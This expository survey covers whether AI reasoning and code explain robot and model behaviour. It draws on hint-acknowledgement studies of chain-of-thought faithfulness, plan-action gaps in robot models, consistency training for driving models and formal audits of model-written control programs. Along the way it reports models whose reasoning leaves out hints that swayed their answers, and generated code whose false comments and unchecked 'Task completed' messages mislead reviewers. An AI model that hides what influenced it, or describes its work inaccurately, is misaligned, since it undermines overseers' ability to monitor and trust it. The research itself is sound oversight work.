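Chen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. When a hint in the prompt had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its chain of thought 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

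*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 openly available reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question without a hint and then with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, and another that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the suggested answer, and used a language model to judge whether the hint was acknowledged in 10,276 such cases. On average, the models acknowledged it in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little to do with model size. Models acknowledged the hint about their own supposed earlier answer least often, at 35.5%, and the hint that offered a stolen answer key most often, at 79.4%.

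The hint experiments test whether the text mentions something that affected the answer, whereas Somov and colleagues' edits test whether the text itself affects the answer. For robot code, the hint results are therefore relevant to why a model wrote a program, but not to what the program makes the robot do.

The measured rates also vary between studies. Young found 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice the earlier figure, and suggests that the difference may come from more explicit hints, an updated version of the model, or a broader standard for what counts as an acknowledgement. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) examines the effect of the standard by having two classifiers judge the same responses. One searched for telltale phrases and sent unclear cases to three language models, while the other asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the reasoning depended on the hint.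 For the professor hints, 883 cases passed the first classifier and failed the second, and 2 did the reverse. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first among the 12 models under one classifier and seventh under the other. Young concludes that rates from studies with different classifiers aren't comparable.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as acknowledging a hint. A model may write "the professor says B" and then work through the problem independently, or it may choose B because the professor said so. A phrase search treats these cases alike. Asking a judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint comes closer to measuring faithfulness, but the judge sees only the written reasoning, which may not be faithful.

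Von Arx and colleagues (2025), writing for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, responded to this research by arguing that reasoning can be informative even when it is unfaithful. Some of Young's own results support this. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compares the reasoning that models write before answering with the answers users see. In 55.4% of 10,506 influenced cases, words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. The reverse happened in 0.5%, and in 11.8% neither text contained such words. The method is crude, since a word like "evaluation" can appear for unrelated reasons. Still, the reasoning contained traces of the hint in most cases, and in more than half of those the answer contained none. A model that reasons before writing a robot program may likewise mention an influence in its reasoning that appears nowhere in the code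 or its comments.

### Plans that a robot's movements don't follow

A robot's actions can contradict its stated reasoning. In an example from *Do What You Say*, a simulated robot has to put soup and butter in a basket. It writes that it now needs to pick up the soup, then grasps the cream cheese. The paper calls this mismatch between a written plan and its physical outcome a faithfulness gap.

Researchers trained a vision-language-action model (VLA) called π0 to alternate between writing a plan and moving. When they trained and tested it on the same ten long household tasks, its written plans were correct every time. Most of its failures came from movements that didn't carry out the plan.

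A filter called SEAL is meant to narrow the gap. Whenever the network writes a new plan, it generates ten candidate sequences of movements, and a simulator predicts how each one will end. GPT-4o, which can read images, compares the scene at the start of the task with the predicted scene and checks whether the candidate would achieve the plan. The robot executes the first candidate that passes.

The filtered robot succeeded 94 to 97% of the time on familiar tasks and beat the other methods by up to 15% on new combinations of learned skills. In the hardest test, which changed the background and the camera's viewpoint, its success rate fell to 45%, still over 17% better than the next-best method.

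The filter is needed because the plan only loosely constrains the movement. Given the same plan and scene, the network can produce one sequence that fetches the soup and another that fetches something else. The filter links plan and movement from outside the network, much as the tool did for Somov and colleagues' models. If someone changed the plan from soup to butter, GPT-4o would accept different candidates, so the plan would help select what the robot does.

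This links stated reasoning to behaviour less strongly than running a program does. The filter can only choose among the candidates it is given, and GPT-4o sometimes misjudges fine contact between the gripper and an object, or scenes where something blocks the view. All the trials were in simulation, where the filter could test each candidate in a copy of the robot's environment. A real robot would need a learned model or a digital replica of its surroundings to make the same predictions.

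A robot program can have a gap between plan and outcome too. If the detector mistakes the cream cheese for soup, `pick_obj("soup")` ends with cream cheese in the gripper. The program still records exactly which command ran, but the outcome doesn't match it. The gap can therefore come from poor perception or control as well as from text that doesn't affect the network's actions, and measuring the gap alone doesn't identify the cause.

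### Driving models and their explanations

Foutter and colleagues asked whether a driving model's reasoning improves along with its driving. They compared two versions of Alpamayo, a VLA that writes an explanation before it predicts the car's path. The first version was trained on annotated recordings of driving. The second was then trained further with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and is rewarded for good ones.

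For 200 driving scenes, an annotator judged whether the two versions' explanations differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. Foutter and colleagues also measured how far each version's predicted path strayed from a human driver's. The second version's path improved most reliably when its explanation was also better, but it often improved when the explanation was the same or worse. The researchers describe the connection between reasoning and driving as weak and inconclusive.

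Better driving with unchanged text doesn't prove that the model ignores the text. Reinforcement learning may have taught the model to carry out the same decision more accurately, for example by braking more smoothly when it slows down for a lorry. Improvement with worse text is harder to explain this way. To settle the matter, the researchers would have had to overwrite the text and see whether the path changed. Their definition of mechanistic faithfulness requires this test, but they consider it impractical as a training objective.

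They trained for consistency instead. Their critic, a small vision-language model called Pinocchio, estimates whether each part of the response fits the part it should follow from, for example whether the path fits the stated justification. It was trained on labels from Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model. On a sample of 100 responses, Gemini's labels matched the majority of four human annotators in 87 to 95% of cases, depending on which parts were compared. The critic reached 87% balanced accuracy, which gives consistent and inconsistent examples equal weight.

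The reward for the driving model then combined two terms:

$$-\mathrm{ADE}(a, a^\star) + \sum_{(u,v)} \lambda_{u,v} \log c_\phi(u,v).$$

ADE is the average distance between the predicted path $a$ and the human driver's path $a^\star$. For each pair of parts $u$ and $v$, $c_\phi$ is the critic's estimate of the probability that they are consistent, and $\lambda$ is a weight. The logarithm makes the penalty very large when the critic is confident that two parts are inconsistent.

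Foutter and colleagues trained on American roads and tested on about 20,000 scenes in Germany. The results below include several other rewards they tried. A response counts as consistent only if Gemini accepts all five pairs.

| Training | Path error (lower is better) | Fully consistent responses |
|---|---|---|
| Annotated recordings only | 6.12 | 27.7% |
| Reward for an accurate path | 4.17 | 43.4% |
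| Reward that tests the reasoning by swapping in other text | 4.20 | 43.9% |
| Reward for reasoning that predicts the path | 5.55 | 25.0% |
| Reward for matching expert reasoning | 4.28 | 57.5% |
| Reward from the Pinocchio critic | 4.32 | 61.4% |

Rewarding only an accurate path raised consistency between the explanations and the driving by almost 16 points, so training for results evidently doesn't always make the two less consistent. Adding the critic raised consistency by another 18 points but slightly reduced accuracy. However, Gemini both labelled the critic's training data and judged the final responses, so some of this gain may reflect Gemini's criteria for consistency. Even a perfect consistency score wouldn't establish that the text controlled the car.

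For the last experiment, the researchers used Gemini to add a hazard to 66 of the German scenes, such as a fire, an oncoming vehicle or a falling cyclist. A good driver would have to change course or speed. In one scene with a cyclist, the model trained only on path accuracy wrote that it should slow down but then sped up. Alpamayo wrote that it would yield, but it steered without braking.

The model trained with the critic responded suitably in its text in 18.2% of scenes and in its path in 31.8%. The path responded to the hazard for the reason the text gave in only 7.6% of scenes. Alpamayo scored 4.6% on this combined measure, a difference Foutter and colleagues report as a 1.6-fold improvement. With one run per scene, that is about five scenes compared with three, far too few to establish that one model is better. The researchers also treat the results as indicating only a direction, partly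 because none of the models had seen AI-generated images in training.

Comparing the critic-trained model's path with its own text is more informative. The path reacted to the hazard in about 21 scenes, and the text accounted for the reaction in about five of them. In the other 16 or so, the car acted suitably but the text didn't account for it. This would be expected if the camera image can affect the path without passing through the text. It isn't proof, because painting in a hazard changes the input to both the path and the text, and either could then go right or wrong independently.

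### Rewriting the text before the robot moves

A more direct test changes the text and keeps the camera image the same. Some VLAs make this easy. The model in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) writes a passage that names the objects in view and the next motion, outputs ten movements, and then writes a new passage. Anyone with access to the system can replace the passage before the network computes the movements.

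In *From Reasoning to Action*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) report results from a system whose reasoning text can be replaced. The network's reasoning consists mostly of numbers that specify how far the gripper should move and turn, whether it should open or close, and where it should appear in the camera image afterwards. A computer can measure how well these numbers agree with the movement that follows, without a language model as judge.

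Before any special training, the movement missed the stated position by just 0.40 cm on average, but the gripper's state (open or closed) matched the text only 69.8% of the time.

The network refines random starting numbers into a movement, so the same text can lead to different movements. Zhang and colleagues reduced the mismatch by keeping the main network fixed and training a small addition to select starting numbers that lead to movements matching the text. The position error fell to 0.17 cm, and gripper agreement rose to 91.8%. Success rose from 47.5% to 51.8% on one simulated benchmark and from 73.5% to 75.5% on another, so the disagreements had evidently caused only a few of the failures.

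GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, then corrected the network's reasoning while the robot worked. With these corrections, the robot's success at inserting a flower rose from 24% to 52% without the alignment training and from 26% to 66% with it. On a task with a chemistry tube, success rose from 22% to 40% without the training and from 30% to 52% with it. The main network was the same in each comparison and the corrections reached it only as text, so the text must have changed the movements. Success rates don't show how often the robot followed a correction, but the improvement is good evidence that embodied reasoning can affect what a robot does.

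However, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected a description of the next movement, which is closer to a command than to a reason. An instruction to move the gripper 3 cm to the left can control the arm without explaining why it should move left. Zhang and colleagues leave reasoning about subgoals and longer plans to future work. The cup program contains both a command to pick up the cup and the condition under which the robot gives it.

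### Robots that do without the text

In Zawalski and colleagues' tests, training a VLA to write reasoning raised its success rate by 28 points. The text may have guided the robot as it worked. Alternatively, learning to write the text may have taught the network to notice useful things, such as where objects are, and it might move just as well without writing anything. Researchers can test this by training a network with reasoning and then letting it act without any. If the gain remains, the text was useful for training but doesn't explain the movements.

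The second possibility is plausible enough that researchers have studied it separately. According to Zhang and colleagues, *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, the 2025 follow-up to that work, examines how learning from reasoning text shapes the network's internal representations. They group it with systems that replace written reasoning with internal numbers that nobody can read.

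Zhang and colleagues compared their text-writing network with one such system, LaST₀. On familiar kitchen tasks in simulation, LaST₀ succeeded 69.0% of the time and the text-writing network 75.5%. Both scored 34.4% on a set of tasks requiring common sense. The two systems differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the text. It does show that a robot can perform nearly as well as a reasoning VLA without producing text for a person to read.

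Engineers also have reason to drop the text because generating it word by word is slow. For their trials on a real robot, Zhang and colleagues replaced the writing step. Small added modules predicted the numbers directly, and fixed rules put them into the usual format. The robot completed between 46.6% and 63.3% of its attempts at three tasks, more than any of the three other systems they tested. They didn't report results for the slower version on the same robot, so it's unclear whether the change hurt performance.

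*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) goes further and claims that chain of thought can make stronger VLAs worse. When a network writes before it moves, the text comes between the current camera image and the decision, although movements have to stay closely tied to that image. The paper therefore tests moving the reasoning later in the process. A network that chooses its movement first and writes afterwards might still describe the movement accurately, but the description couldn't have caused it, and editing the description wouldn't change what the robot had already done.

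## Proofs, tests and human reading of model-written control programs

A robot's verbal explanation usually covers one movement it has just made or is about to make. The robot's program also determines how it will respond to sensor readings it has never received, including in branches that have never run. People can therefore check claims about everything the program could do before anyone switches the robot on.

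### Claims about every reading

Suppose an inspector wants to be sure that the cup program never picks up a cup measured at less than half a metre from a person. Trials can't settle this, because they cover only the distances that happen to come up. The inspector can instead treat the measured distance as an unknown, $d$, and ask whether any value would break the rule. The program reaches `pick_obj` only when the test `distance_to_person(cup) < 0.5` comes out false, so a violation would need a value of $d$ that satisfies

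$$d < 0.5 \quad\text{and}\quad \neg(d < 0.5).$$

The symbol $\neg$ means "not". No number satisfies both conditions, so the rule holds for every distance, including ones the cameras have never measured. If the model had written 0.2 in the program instead, the second condition would be $\neg(d < 0.2)$, and a distance of 0.3 m would satisfy both. The inspector would then have a counterexample, a reading that makes the robot break the rule.

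Software called an SMT solver, such as the widely used Z3, can do this search automatically. Given a set of conditions, it either finds values that satisfy them all, proves that no such values exist, or stops without an answer. To prove a specification, which is a precise statement of what a program must or must not do, an engineer gives Z3 the program's logic and the opposite of the specification. If no values satisfy both, the specification holds for every input in the ranges the engineer set.

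Nobody can check the sentence "I leave cups that are close to people" this way. The word "close" has no exact value, and even a precise sentence wouldn't control the arm. A solver could show that the sentence follows from other sentences, but not that the robot will act on it.

A proof depends on how well the solver's conditions match the program. Suppose `distance_to_person` fails and returns NaN ("not a number"). In Python, `NaN < 0.5` is false, so the robot would pick up the cup however close the person was. A proof that treats $d$ as an ordinary number misses this case. The proof also covers only the measured distance, which may be wrong.

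### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, states that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has a given property of behaviour, such as never closing the gripper. The theorem applies to any such property that some programs have and others lack.

This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose someone had a perfect checker for "never closes the gripper". They could take any calculation that doesn't use the gripper and write a program that runs the calculation and then closes the gripper. The gripper would close only if the calculation stopped, so the checker's answer would show whether the calculation stops. Since this would work for any calculation, the checker would do what Turing showed to be impossible.

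The theorem still allows a checker that works on some programs and returns no answer for others, and many control programs are simple enough to check. The cup program goes through a finite list of cups once, so it must finish if its primitives do. The solver can treat each result from the cameras as an unknown value, without analysing the neural network that produced it.

The loop from *Code as Policies* that moves a robot right until it sees an apple is harder to check. Its code doesn't limit the number of passes, so whether it ends depends on what the robot sees in the kitchen. If an engineer adds a limit of 100 passes, the loop is certain to end, again provided that the primitives end, and a solver can examine every pass. The check can still take a long time, because the number of paths through a program grows quickly with the number of branches. Twenty independent `if` statements in a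 row allow more than a million paths.

### An audit of 174 steel-rolling programs

Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026), in *From Language Models to Control Policies*, applied these methods to 174 programs written by a language model. The programs control a simulated steel mill rather than a robot, but their design is close to code-as-policy.

In hot rolling, a mill squeezes a heated slab of steel between rollers in several passes until it reaches a target thickness. Before each pass, the program receives measurements such as the slab's thickness, temperature and the size of the grains in the metal, along with a list of the thickness reductions currently allowed, in steps of 0.1 mm. It then sets how much thickness to remove, how long to wait between passes and how fast to roll. A job ends when the slab reaches its target or after 25 passes.

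Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, wrote the programs by trial and error. It proposed three strategies in words, chose one, turned it into code, and received detailed results from eight simulated jobs before trying again. The best program averaged a reward of 55.5 on those jobs, compared with 41.0 for a simple controller the researchers wrote by hand.

The audit has five layers. The first makes 29 checks on a program's text, without running it, for problems such as forbidden imports and possible division by zero. The second, interval analysis, works out the range of each intermediate result. For example, if the current thickness is between 5 and 110 mm and the target is between 5 and 15 mm, the current thickness minus the target must be between −10 and 105 mm.

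The third layer is a catalogue of 11 specifications for steel rolling. Z3 tries to prove these in the fourth layer, and the fifth layer tests any that Z3 couldn't decide. It runs each program on 200 random inputs and seven awkward ones that the researchers chose, such as a slab 0.1 mm above its target. This property-based testing checks whether each result has a required property, so it doesn't need a list of correct answers.

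Some of the specifications compare two situations. One requires that a thicker slab never gets a smaller reduction than a thinner one. To check it, Z3 needs two copies of the program that receive the same inputs $x$ apart from the thicknesses $h_1$ and $h_2$. If $r$ is the reduction the program chooses, Z3 searches for values that satisfy

$$h_1 > h_2 \quad\text{and}\quad r(h_1, x) < r(h_2, x).$$

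The table gives the results for seven of the 11 specifications, as numbers of programs.

| Specification | Proved | Counterexample found | Left to testing | Failed a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never rolls the slab below its target thickness | 174 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Never exceeds the mill's limit on reduction | 174 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Never chooses a negative reduction | 174 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Thicker slab never gets a smaller reduction | 0 | 0 | 174 | 13 |
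| Smaller grains never get a shorter wait | 98 | 0 | 76 | 0 |
| Higher force never leads to faster rolling | 45 | 2 | 127 | 0 |
| Rolling speed responds to force or temperature | 0 | 0 | 174 | 92 |

Z3 proved the first three specifications, which concern safety, for all 174 programs. These proofs cover every combination of inputs in the stated ranges, so they establish more than any number of simulated jobs could. The whole audit took a median of 0.05 seconds per program. As the last row shows, 92 programs never changed the rolling speed in response to force or temperature on the test inputs. An observer could easily miss this while watching a few successful jobs.

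However, the safety proofs depend more on the list of allowed reductions than on the programs. Every program chooses its reduction from this list, using operations that the audit's translator can't convert into conditions for Z3. Siboni and colleagues instead proved that every reduction on the list is safe. The list leaves out any reduction that exceeds one of three limits: the mill's limit, 70% of the slab's current thickness, or the thickness still to be removed. Any program that keeps to the list therefore meets all three safety specifications, and the simulator enforces the list anyway. This protects the mill well, but the protection doesn't depend on the program, just as a `pick_obj` function that never moves a robot near people would be safe for them whatever program called it.

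The proofs also assume that the program returns an answer without crashing. They cover mills with reduction limits between 20 and 50 mm. When Siboni and colleagues simulated a mill with a 60 mm limit, a few programs tried to read past the end of the list and crashed.

The safety specifications also do not cover everything that could damage a mill. They apply to the program's choices, but the resulting force depends on the physics of the steel as well. In 81 simulated jobs, the best program exceeded the limits on force or torque 13 times, compared with 4 times for the hand-written controller.

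### How the best program stalled

Siboni and colleagues then tried the programs on 42 unfamiliar jobs, with thicker slabs, thinner targets and other changes. The best program had passed the audit without an error, but it failed to finish five of the jobs, compared with two for the hand-written controller.

In simplified form, the best program chooses its reduction like this:

```python
remaining = thickness - target

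if 0 < remaining <= largest_allowed:
    return remaining

if remaining < largest_allowed:
    # CONSERVATIVE: split into two passes
    reduction = remaining * 0.5
else:
    reduction = thickness * (1 - exp(-strain))
```

The first `if` statement is the finishing branch, which removes all the remaining thickness in one pass when the mill allows it. The last line uses `strain` to calculate what fraction of the current thickness to remove. The program sets `strain` to 0.8, 0.4 or 0.1, depending on grain size.

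One of the failed jobs was to roll a 100 mm slab down to 2 mm. After several passes the slab was 5.400015 mm thick, which left 3.400015 mm to remove. The list of reductions goes up in steps of 0.1 mm, so the largest one that didn't exceed the remainder was 3.4 mm. The finishing branch runs only if the remainder is less than or equal to that reduction. The remainder was 0.000015 mm larger, so the program skipped the branch.

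The second `if` statement failed for the same reason, and the program went on to the last line. With a strain of 0.1, this line gives 5.400015 × (1 − e<sup>−0.1</sup>), or about 0.51 mm, which the program rounded to 0.5 mm. But the simulator ignores any reduction below 1 mm, so the slab went through the rollers unchanged. The program then received the same measurements and chose 0.5 mm again, and this repeated until the job ran out of passes. The problem was predictable from the simulator's source code, which was included in Gemini's prompt.

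None of the 11 specifications required the program to make progress. A program that always chose a reduction of zero would meet all three safety specifications. Siboni and colleagues suggest a specification that would have caught the fault. It requires the program to remove at least 1 mm whenever at least 1 mm remains and the mill allows a 1 mm pass. They expect to be able to check it with the same simplified treatment of the list. That may not be enough, because the list also includes 0.5 mm and a proof would have to follow how the program chooses between the values.

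The audit did not cover a target of 2 mm, so its results do not apply directly to this job. But the same fault occurs within the range it did cover. With a target of 5 mm, the program removes 2.0 mm from a slab 7.00 mm thick but only 0.7 mm from one 7.05 mm thick. This violates the specification that a thicker slab never gets a smaller reduction, but none of the 207 test inputs exposed it. Random thicknesses rarely fall on an exact tenth of a millimetre, so the tests probably seldom reached the finishing branch.

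The branch labelled "CONSERVATIVE" can never run while there is steel left to remove. It requires the remainder to be smaller than the largest allowed reduction, but in that case the finishing branch has already returned an answer. Someone who read only the comment would expect the program to finish cautiously in two passes, but it finishes in one or, on the five failed jobs, not at all. A reader can tell from the code that the comment is false without knowing why Gemini wrote it. The audit gave three warnings about this program, but none concerned the unused branch.

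The researchers found the stall in simulation, then traced it to a single comparison in the program's text. From the text, they could also see that it would affect other jobs and write a rule to exclude it. If a VLA stalled in the same way, its weights would contain no such line. Another remedy required no reading. The researchers simulated each new job with four programs from the same search and kept the best result, which left only one of the 42 jobs unfinished.

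### Proofs of the wrong program

The audit software also had faults, one of which produced false proofs. A program might set its reduction to zero at the start and later call a helper function to calculate the real value. The translator couldn't process the helper function, and it kept the zero when it should have marked the value as unknown. Z3 then checked a version of the program in which the reduction was always zero. That version never gives a thicker slab a smaller reduction, so Z3 proved the specification.

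The fault in the translator led Z3 to prove this specification for 63 programs, including the best one, which violates it, and to report counterexamples for another 45. After Siboni and colleagues corrected the translator, Z3 could neither prove nor disprove the specification for any of the 174 programs, so all of them had to be checked by testing.

In a separate mistake, the audit checked the specification on grain size and waiting time by comparing a fixed formula with itself instead of examining the programs, so it reported a proof for all 174. The corrected audit proved that 98 met the specification. Two other errors, in the test inputs, made 22 programs appear to break rules they had followed.

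Siboni and colleagues found these faults when they ran the audit on the whole collection, and fixed them before reporting their final results. They conclude that software for verifying generated code needs tests of its own. Z3 made no error, since each false proof was valid for the conditions it received. As with Thompson's compiler, the fault was in the translation from the text that people could read to the version that the machine processed. An inspector who relies on a proof therefore has to trust the solver and either trust the translator or check it independently.

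Summaries of results can also mislead. The audit lists all ten of the solver's checks as passed for the best program, but Z3 proved only three of them and left the other seven to testing.

### People who edited programs

A solver can check only the specifications somebody has thought of, and reading the program is one way to notice missing ones. Trivedi and colleagues tested whether people could read programs well enough to improve them. The programs came from the researchers' search system, LEAPS, rather than from a language model.

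The three participants had programming experience but didn't know the tasks or the small language that LEAPS uses. Each had 30 minutes per program to understand it and raise its reward, first by changing up to five statements and then, in a fresh attempt, by changing up to three. The table shows the average rewards, with 1.0 as the maximum.

| Task | Original program | Up to 3 edits | Up to 5 edits |
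|---|---|---|---|
| TopOff | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Harvester | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Trivedi and colleagues report average improvements of 97.1% with three edits and 125% with five. Most of the gain comes from FourCorner, where the original program made the agent turn right more than twenty times in a row and performed so poorly that the reward could triple. In one edited version, a participant added a loop that sends the agent round the grid and puts a marker in each corner. This edit takes some understanding of the program, but it is closer to writing a solution than to finding a subtle fault.

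Besides reading the program, participants could watch the agent carry out the current version and see its reward on screen, so they could tell at once whether an edit helped. The study had no group that worked from the text alone, so it can't separate the value of reading the program from the value of running it. The three-edit attempt also came second, when participants already knew the program.

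The study does show that people can edit a specific part of a program to get the behaviour they want, which they can't do with a network's weights. But the participants knew that each program was flawed and could see its score. An inspector deciding whether to approve a robot program has to judge whether it has a fault at all, and may have no score that reveals one. For example, the stalled steel program had the highest score in its collection.

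### Language models as readers

*Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, 2023) uses language models as readers because studies with human readers are expensive. Its method gives each program a score, called LINT, meant to measure how interpretable the program is.

One copy of GPT-4 reads a program and explains it in plain language, without programming terms or a line-by-line account. A second copy sees the explanation, but not the program, and tries to write a program that behaves in the same way. A third checks the explanation for programming jargon. For a set $\Pi$ of $n$ programs, the score is

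$$\mathrm{LINT}(\Pi, B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\pi \in \Pi} B\big(\pi,\, \mathcal{L}_r(\mathcal{L}_e(\pi))\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_e(\pi)$ is the explanation of program $\pi$, and $\mathcal{L}_r$ turns that explanation back into a program. $B$ measures how similarly the two programs behave, from 0 to 1. The second copy makes five attempts, and only the best one counts.

Bashir and colleagues first tried this on ten short C programs for tasks such as sorting and calculating square roots, and all ten scored 1.0. Ten programs that did the same jobs but came from a contest for deliberately unreadable code scored 0. GPT-4 had probably seen many ordinary sorting programs in training, so the perfect scores may partly reflect recognition.

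A second test, closer to robot control, used 20 programs that a search algorithm had written to play a strategy game. Programs reconstructed from GPT-4's explanations chose the same action as the originals 94.5% of the time. When the researchers inserted lines that had no effect on play, agreement fell to 86.6% with 10 such lines and 73.2% with 23. A different program picked at random from the set agreed with the original 73.3% of the time, so by this measure GPT-4's explanations of programs with 23 useless lines were no more informative than a random guess from the set.

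Models can also write useless code without being asked to, as the "CONSERVATIVE" branch shows. The branch does nothing to the slab, but it can mislead readers about how the program finishes a job.

Bashir and colleagues had no results from human readers to compare with the scores, and they say user studies should remain the gold standard. GPT-4 may have information about a game that a beginner lacks, or have little information about a language that a human expert knows well. Human readers might also recognise useless lines more easily than GPT-4 did, or give up on them sooner. The scores are better evidence of how well a 2023 model could read the programs than of how well a person could.

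In *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025) gave models the more exacting task of predicting a program's exact output. This is close to what Lipton calls simulatability, with a model in place of the person. They used 427 Python programs from two collections of coding problems, averaging 8 lines in one collection and 12 in the other. Each program had 12 inputs: five ordinary, five at the limits of what the program should accept, and two invalid ones that should cause an error.

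Four reasoning models worked through the programs in words, without running them. Their accuracy ranged from 85% to 98%, depending on the model, the collection and the type of input. Across all four models, 5.9% of predictions were wrong for ordinary inputs and 10.8% for inputs at the limits. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Abdollahi and colleagues sorted the mistakes into nine categories. Computation errors were the most common and made up about half of the failures on inputs at the limits. They include mistakes with floating-point numbers, the format in which computers store most decimals. The stall at 3.400015 mm depended on a tiny floating-point difference at the boundary between two branches, so it combined two things that were difficult for the models.

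Some models also misjudged which code would run. One program had a loop set to count down from −11 to 0. The loop never runs because −11 is already below 0, but Claude 4 Sonnet reasoned as if it had counted up from −11 to −1. A model that makes this kind of mistake could describe a branch that never runs, such as "CONSERVATIVE", as part of a program's behaviour. In other cases, a model got every step right but copied the final answer wrongly.

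A model's account of a program is therefore another verbal explanation, which may not match what the program does. But a model or person reviewing a robot program can check the account by running the doubtful parts instead of predicting their results. For example, Python evaluates `3.400015 <= 3.4` as false almost instantly. Abdollahi and colleagues corrected 58% of the computation errors by giving the models reliable intermediate results from a tool.

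## Robot trials that show what the program text leaves out

A proof about the cup program covers every distance that `distance_to_person` could return, but it doesn't show that the distance is correct or that the cup will reach the sink. The code shows only which commands the robot will receive, given what the primitives return.

### From commands to outcomes

Suppose an open cupboard door hides the person at the table from the cameras, apart from the hand beside the second cup. The detector doesn't recognise a hand as a person, but it detects someone in the hallway, 3.1 m from the cup. `distance_to_person` returns the distance to the nearest detected person, which is 3.1. Because that is not below 0.5, the arm reaches for the cup beside the person's hand. Every line runs as written, and the proof still holds because the robot measured 3.1 m.

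Let $w_t$ be the real state of the kitchen at step $t$. The robot's next effect on the kitchen then depends on three equations:

$$s_t = D(w_t), \qquad a_t = \mathrm{Exec}(P, L, s_{1:t}), \qquad w_{t+1} = F(w_t, a_t).$$

The middle equation, with the program $P$ and its libraries $L$, comes from the argument for faithfulness by construction. The sensors $D$ turn the state of the kitchen into readings, and the physics $F$ turns the command into a new state. The six lines of the cup program are only $P$, and each problem lies outside it. The door blocks the sensors' view ($D$), the network can't recognise a person from a hand ($L$), and a wet cup slips out of the gripper ($F$).

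The same program can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. For CaP-X, Fu and colleagues had experienced robot programmers on their team write one fixed script per task for each set of primitives. The programmers' code for stacking one cube on another succeeded in 73 of 100 simulated trials and 21 of 25 trials on a real arm. Because each script stayed the same between trials, its text can't explain why some attempts failed and others succeeded.

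Some failures began with object detection. In a simulated test with groceries, a coding agent called CaP-Agent0 wrote programs that called SAM 3, a network that outlines objects from a text description, to find the "alphabet soup can". SAM 3 often outlined a can of tomato sauce instead. With the objects in swapped positions, the robot put the soup in the basket in only one of 50 trials. Fu and colleagues also report bad grasps and collisions in these tests, so SAM 3 probably doesn't account for every failure.

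A program's own messages can also mislead. In one of the published CaP-Agent0 programs, the function `pick_object` closes the gripper, lifts the arm and returns `True` without checking whether the gripper holds anything. Later the program opens the gripper and, again without a check, prints "Task completed." The code makes clear that these signals mean only that the program reached those lines, but someone who reads only the log might take them as evidence of success.

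### Perception and primitives in CaP-X

Fu and colleagues measured how much programs depend on perception and primitives. They tested 12 models in simulation on seven core tasks, from lifting a cube to passing an object between two arms. They ran 100 trials per task in each tier, a fixed combination of perception, primitives and feedback. In the four tiers below, the model writes one program and can't revise it.

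| Tier | Source of object positions | Primitives | Examples of their use |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Simulator's exact values | High-level | No |
| S2 | Camera images | High-level | No |
| S3 | Camera images | Low-level | Yes |
| S4 | Camera images | Low-level | No |

Average success fell at every step from S1 to S4. S1 and S2 offer the same type of primitives, so the drop between them reflects the effect of relying on imperfect perception. Fu and colleagues faced this problem when they trained a small model by rewarding successful programs. They used exact positions in training because errors in perception and control can cause "otherwise correct programs to fail during execution", which would have penalised the model for good code.

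Success fell from S2 to S3, when the primitives changed to low-level ones. More programs crashed in S3, but the researchers say this explains only part of the drop. The human-written scripts, which took hours or sometimes weeks to debug, averaged 88.5%, and no model matched them in S4. CaP-Agent0, which also used low-level primitives but could revise its programs, averaged 68.3%, with results ranging from 100% at wiping up a spill to 0% at inserting a peg.

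One CaP-X program stacks a red cube on a green one in about 20 lines, including comments. It calls a high-level primitive, `sample_grasp_pose("red cube")`, and moves the arm to the pose it returns. The reader learns which cube the robot will grasp, but not how the robot chooses where to hold it.

With low-level primitives, the program has to choose a grasp itself. A CaP-Agent0 program that stacks two objects on a third is about 170 lines long. Such programs get a list of possible grasps from a neural network, convert them to the robot's coordinates and select one. Another published program checks the grasps from the highest score down and takes the first that points steeply enough towards the table. If none does, it takes the highest-scoring grasp.

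A reader can find mistakes in this rule because it is written in the program. The program prints that it is evaluating the top 10 grasps, but the loop goes through as many as 20. A comment describes the test as requiring "at least 60 degrees downward tilt", while the condition, `approach_vec[2] < -0.5`, accepts anything steeper than 30 degrees below the horizontal. But a reader has to work through a lot of geometry to find these two small discrepancies, and might miss a more serious one.

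Code moved into a library can still be readable. Fu and colleagues collected functions that models kept rewriting and turned nine of them into a shared library. One of these, `select_top_down_grasp`, is ordinary Python that an inspector can read. The network behind `plan_grasp`, which supplies the possible grasps and their scores, isn't readable in this way. Even the low-level programs therefore depend on decisions that an inspector can't explain by reading the code.

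### Skills that choose their own movements

Some designs leave most of the movement to a neural network. *CaPtain* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes several recent systems in which the code selects a skill, such as grasping or placing, and the skill determines how the robot approaches and holds the object. In one of these systems, called PyRUA, a small language model writes code that can call a vision-language-action model (VLA).

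If `pick_obj` in the cup program were such a skill, the six lines would still show why the robot chose the third cup, 0.9 m from the person, but not whether the arm would pass close to the person's face on the way. The 0.5 m rule limits which cups the robot may pick up, not the arm's path.

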